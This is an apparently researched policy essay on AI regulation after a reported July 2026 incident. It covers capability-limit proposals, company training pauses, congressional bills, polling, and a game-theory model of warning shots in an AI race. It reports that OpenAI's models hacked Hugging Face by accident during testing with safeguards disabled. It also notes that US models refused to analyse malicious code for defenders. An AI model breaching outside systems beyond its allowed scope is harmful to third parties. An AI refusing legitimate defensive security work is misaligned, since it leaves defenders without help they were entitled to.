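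On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Altman and Brockman would combine it with other tests, which seems necessary because further training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Their essay commits OpenAI to publishing its models' perplexity, but not to stopping at any particular level.

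Anthropic announced its six-week training delay the same day. Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety and security was too slow by January 2027. According to The National, he denied that any incident had caused the delay. But in September he had named the July attack as a reason for slowing down, so the attack probably influenced him indirectly. The delay may also be the one Anthropic disclosed to investors in October.

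### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats in the November elections, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets in January. If he vetoed an AI bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone voted. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

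In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 binding ballot measures to restrict data centres, but these have little to do with AI systems escaping control.

AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which proposals could become law. Congress hadn't settled whether a federal law should override state ones or whether the Senate should create a committee on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders wanted to protect their own areas of responsibility and were lobbying against a special AI panel.

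The bills have nevertheless become stricter since the summer. In November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, so she may lose the Republican support that made the original bill promising. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus whose tasks include quickly assessing AI incidents and advising Congress on how to respond.

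Five months without a federal law is weak evidence that the warning failed. Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and more than a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In both cases the harm was far greater than the damage to Hugging Face.

### Did public opinion move?

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Eight in ten Americans also wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

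YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. People who want AI to slow down may therefore still oppose a rule they expect to help China.

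Many Americans held similar views long before July. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, about the same as in 2023.

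These polls can't show whether the attack changed opinion, because they used different questions and the earlier ones date from at least a year before the attack. Measuring its effect would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after July. The attack may have mattered more by making politicians pay attention to a worry most voters already had.

### Why a warning shot might not slow the race

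Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot won't slow a race to build AI that matches or surpasses people at all mental work, unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. In his model, two competitors decide whether to deploy such a system. It is worth V, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both competitors suffer a loss of D. The one that doesn't deploy gets a share S of the benefits. The payoffs are

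deploying first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

letting the rival deploy: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2S) × π × V is greater than I.

Suppose the system is worth $10 trillion, costs $1 trillion and has an 80% chance of being safe. A warning shot then leads both competitors to raise their estimate of a catastrophe's cost from $50 trillion to $100 trillion. The amounts below are in trillions of dollars.

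| Situation | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | −3 | −10 | 7 |
| After the warning | −13 | −20 | 7 |
| Before, if the rival's system is only 70% safe | −3 | −15 | 12 |
| After, if the rival's system is only 70% safe | −13 | −30 | 17 |
| Before, if the loser gets 45% of the benefits | −6.6 | −6.4 | −0.2 |

The warning makes both options worse but leaves the advantage of deploying first unchanged. If each competitor believes it is the more careful one, the warning makes racing more attractive. Sharing the benefits removes the reason to race. A large enough penalty would too, if only the company that deploys an unsafe system has to pay it.

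The result depends on assuming that the winner takes nearly everything and that waiting doesn't make anyone safer, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose instead that the leader can wait a year without losing, and that research in that year raises the chance of safety to 90%. Before the warning, waiting is then worth $6 trillion more than deploying at once, and after the warning it is worth $11 trillion more. In this case a warning shot gives the leader a good reason to slow down. Tan accepts that a leader would be more cautious if it could verify that its rival was far behind. He also cites a RAND model in which competitors who choose before a race begins can hold back together, if they think the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning.

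The company pauses don't fit the simplest version of Tan's model. OpenAI stopped work that it considered commercially valuable, without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. But the pauses were short, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic dropped out of the race. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. The companies also had private reasons to stop, because another attack could lead to lost customers, lawsuits and new rules, mainly for the company responsible. Tan's model predicts more caution when a company bears most of the losses it causes.

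The pauses therefore don't show that a company would hold back from a system it expected to win the whole race. The model also doesn't rule out warning shots leading to regulation. Tan thinks a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to impose liability or make companies share the benefits, so its effect may depend mostly on what governments do.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

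Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI's apology for the attack was also an advertisement. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it described its models as so capable that they had hacked a real business by accident. Hugging Face also became a customer by joining OpenAI's programme for defensive security tools. Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack, but she thinks its account made a failure of ordinary security look like evidence that its models were extraordinarily powerful.

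She worries that this will lead Congress to pass the wrong law. A kill switch is meant for a machine too powerful to control, but she thinks the attack mainly showed that a company had disabled its own safeguards and built a poor testing environment. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Something similar happened with the drug law that followed thalidomide.

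People in the industry drew other lessons. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said his staff had needed an open model without restrictions to investigate it, because American companies' models refused to analyse the malicious code. They used a Chinese one. His account is an argument for fewer safeguards on some models.

Before the attack, David Sacks made a different accusation against Anthropic, that it used fear to obtain rules only large companies could follow. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI complains that Anthropic has lobbied for too little regulation. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill it has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Both accusations could be partly true, since a weak national law might protect Anthropic from stricter rules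 and still burden smaller competitors.

The best reply to the sceptics is that the danger doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the police and suspected a leading AI developer before OpenAI commented publicly. OpenAI's admission also led to official inquiries and a demand from fifteen attorneys general that it preserve all relevant data, which makes admitting to the attack a risky way to advertise. If OpenAI was careless, as Klonick argues, that is a reason to regulate it, even for people who doubt that AI will ever escape human control.

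The companies' lobbying shows more clearly than their essays whether they really want limits. Bullock suggests drafting the strong federal bill that Amodei's November essay describes, then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
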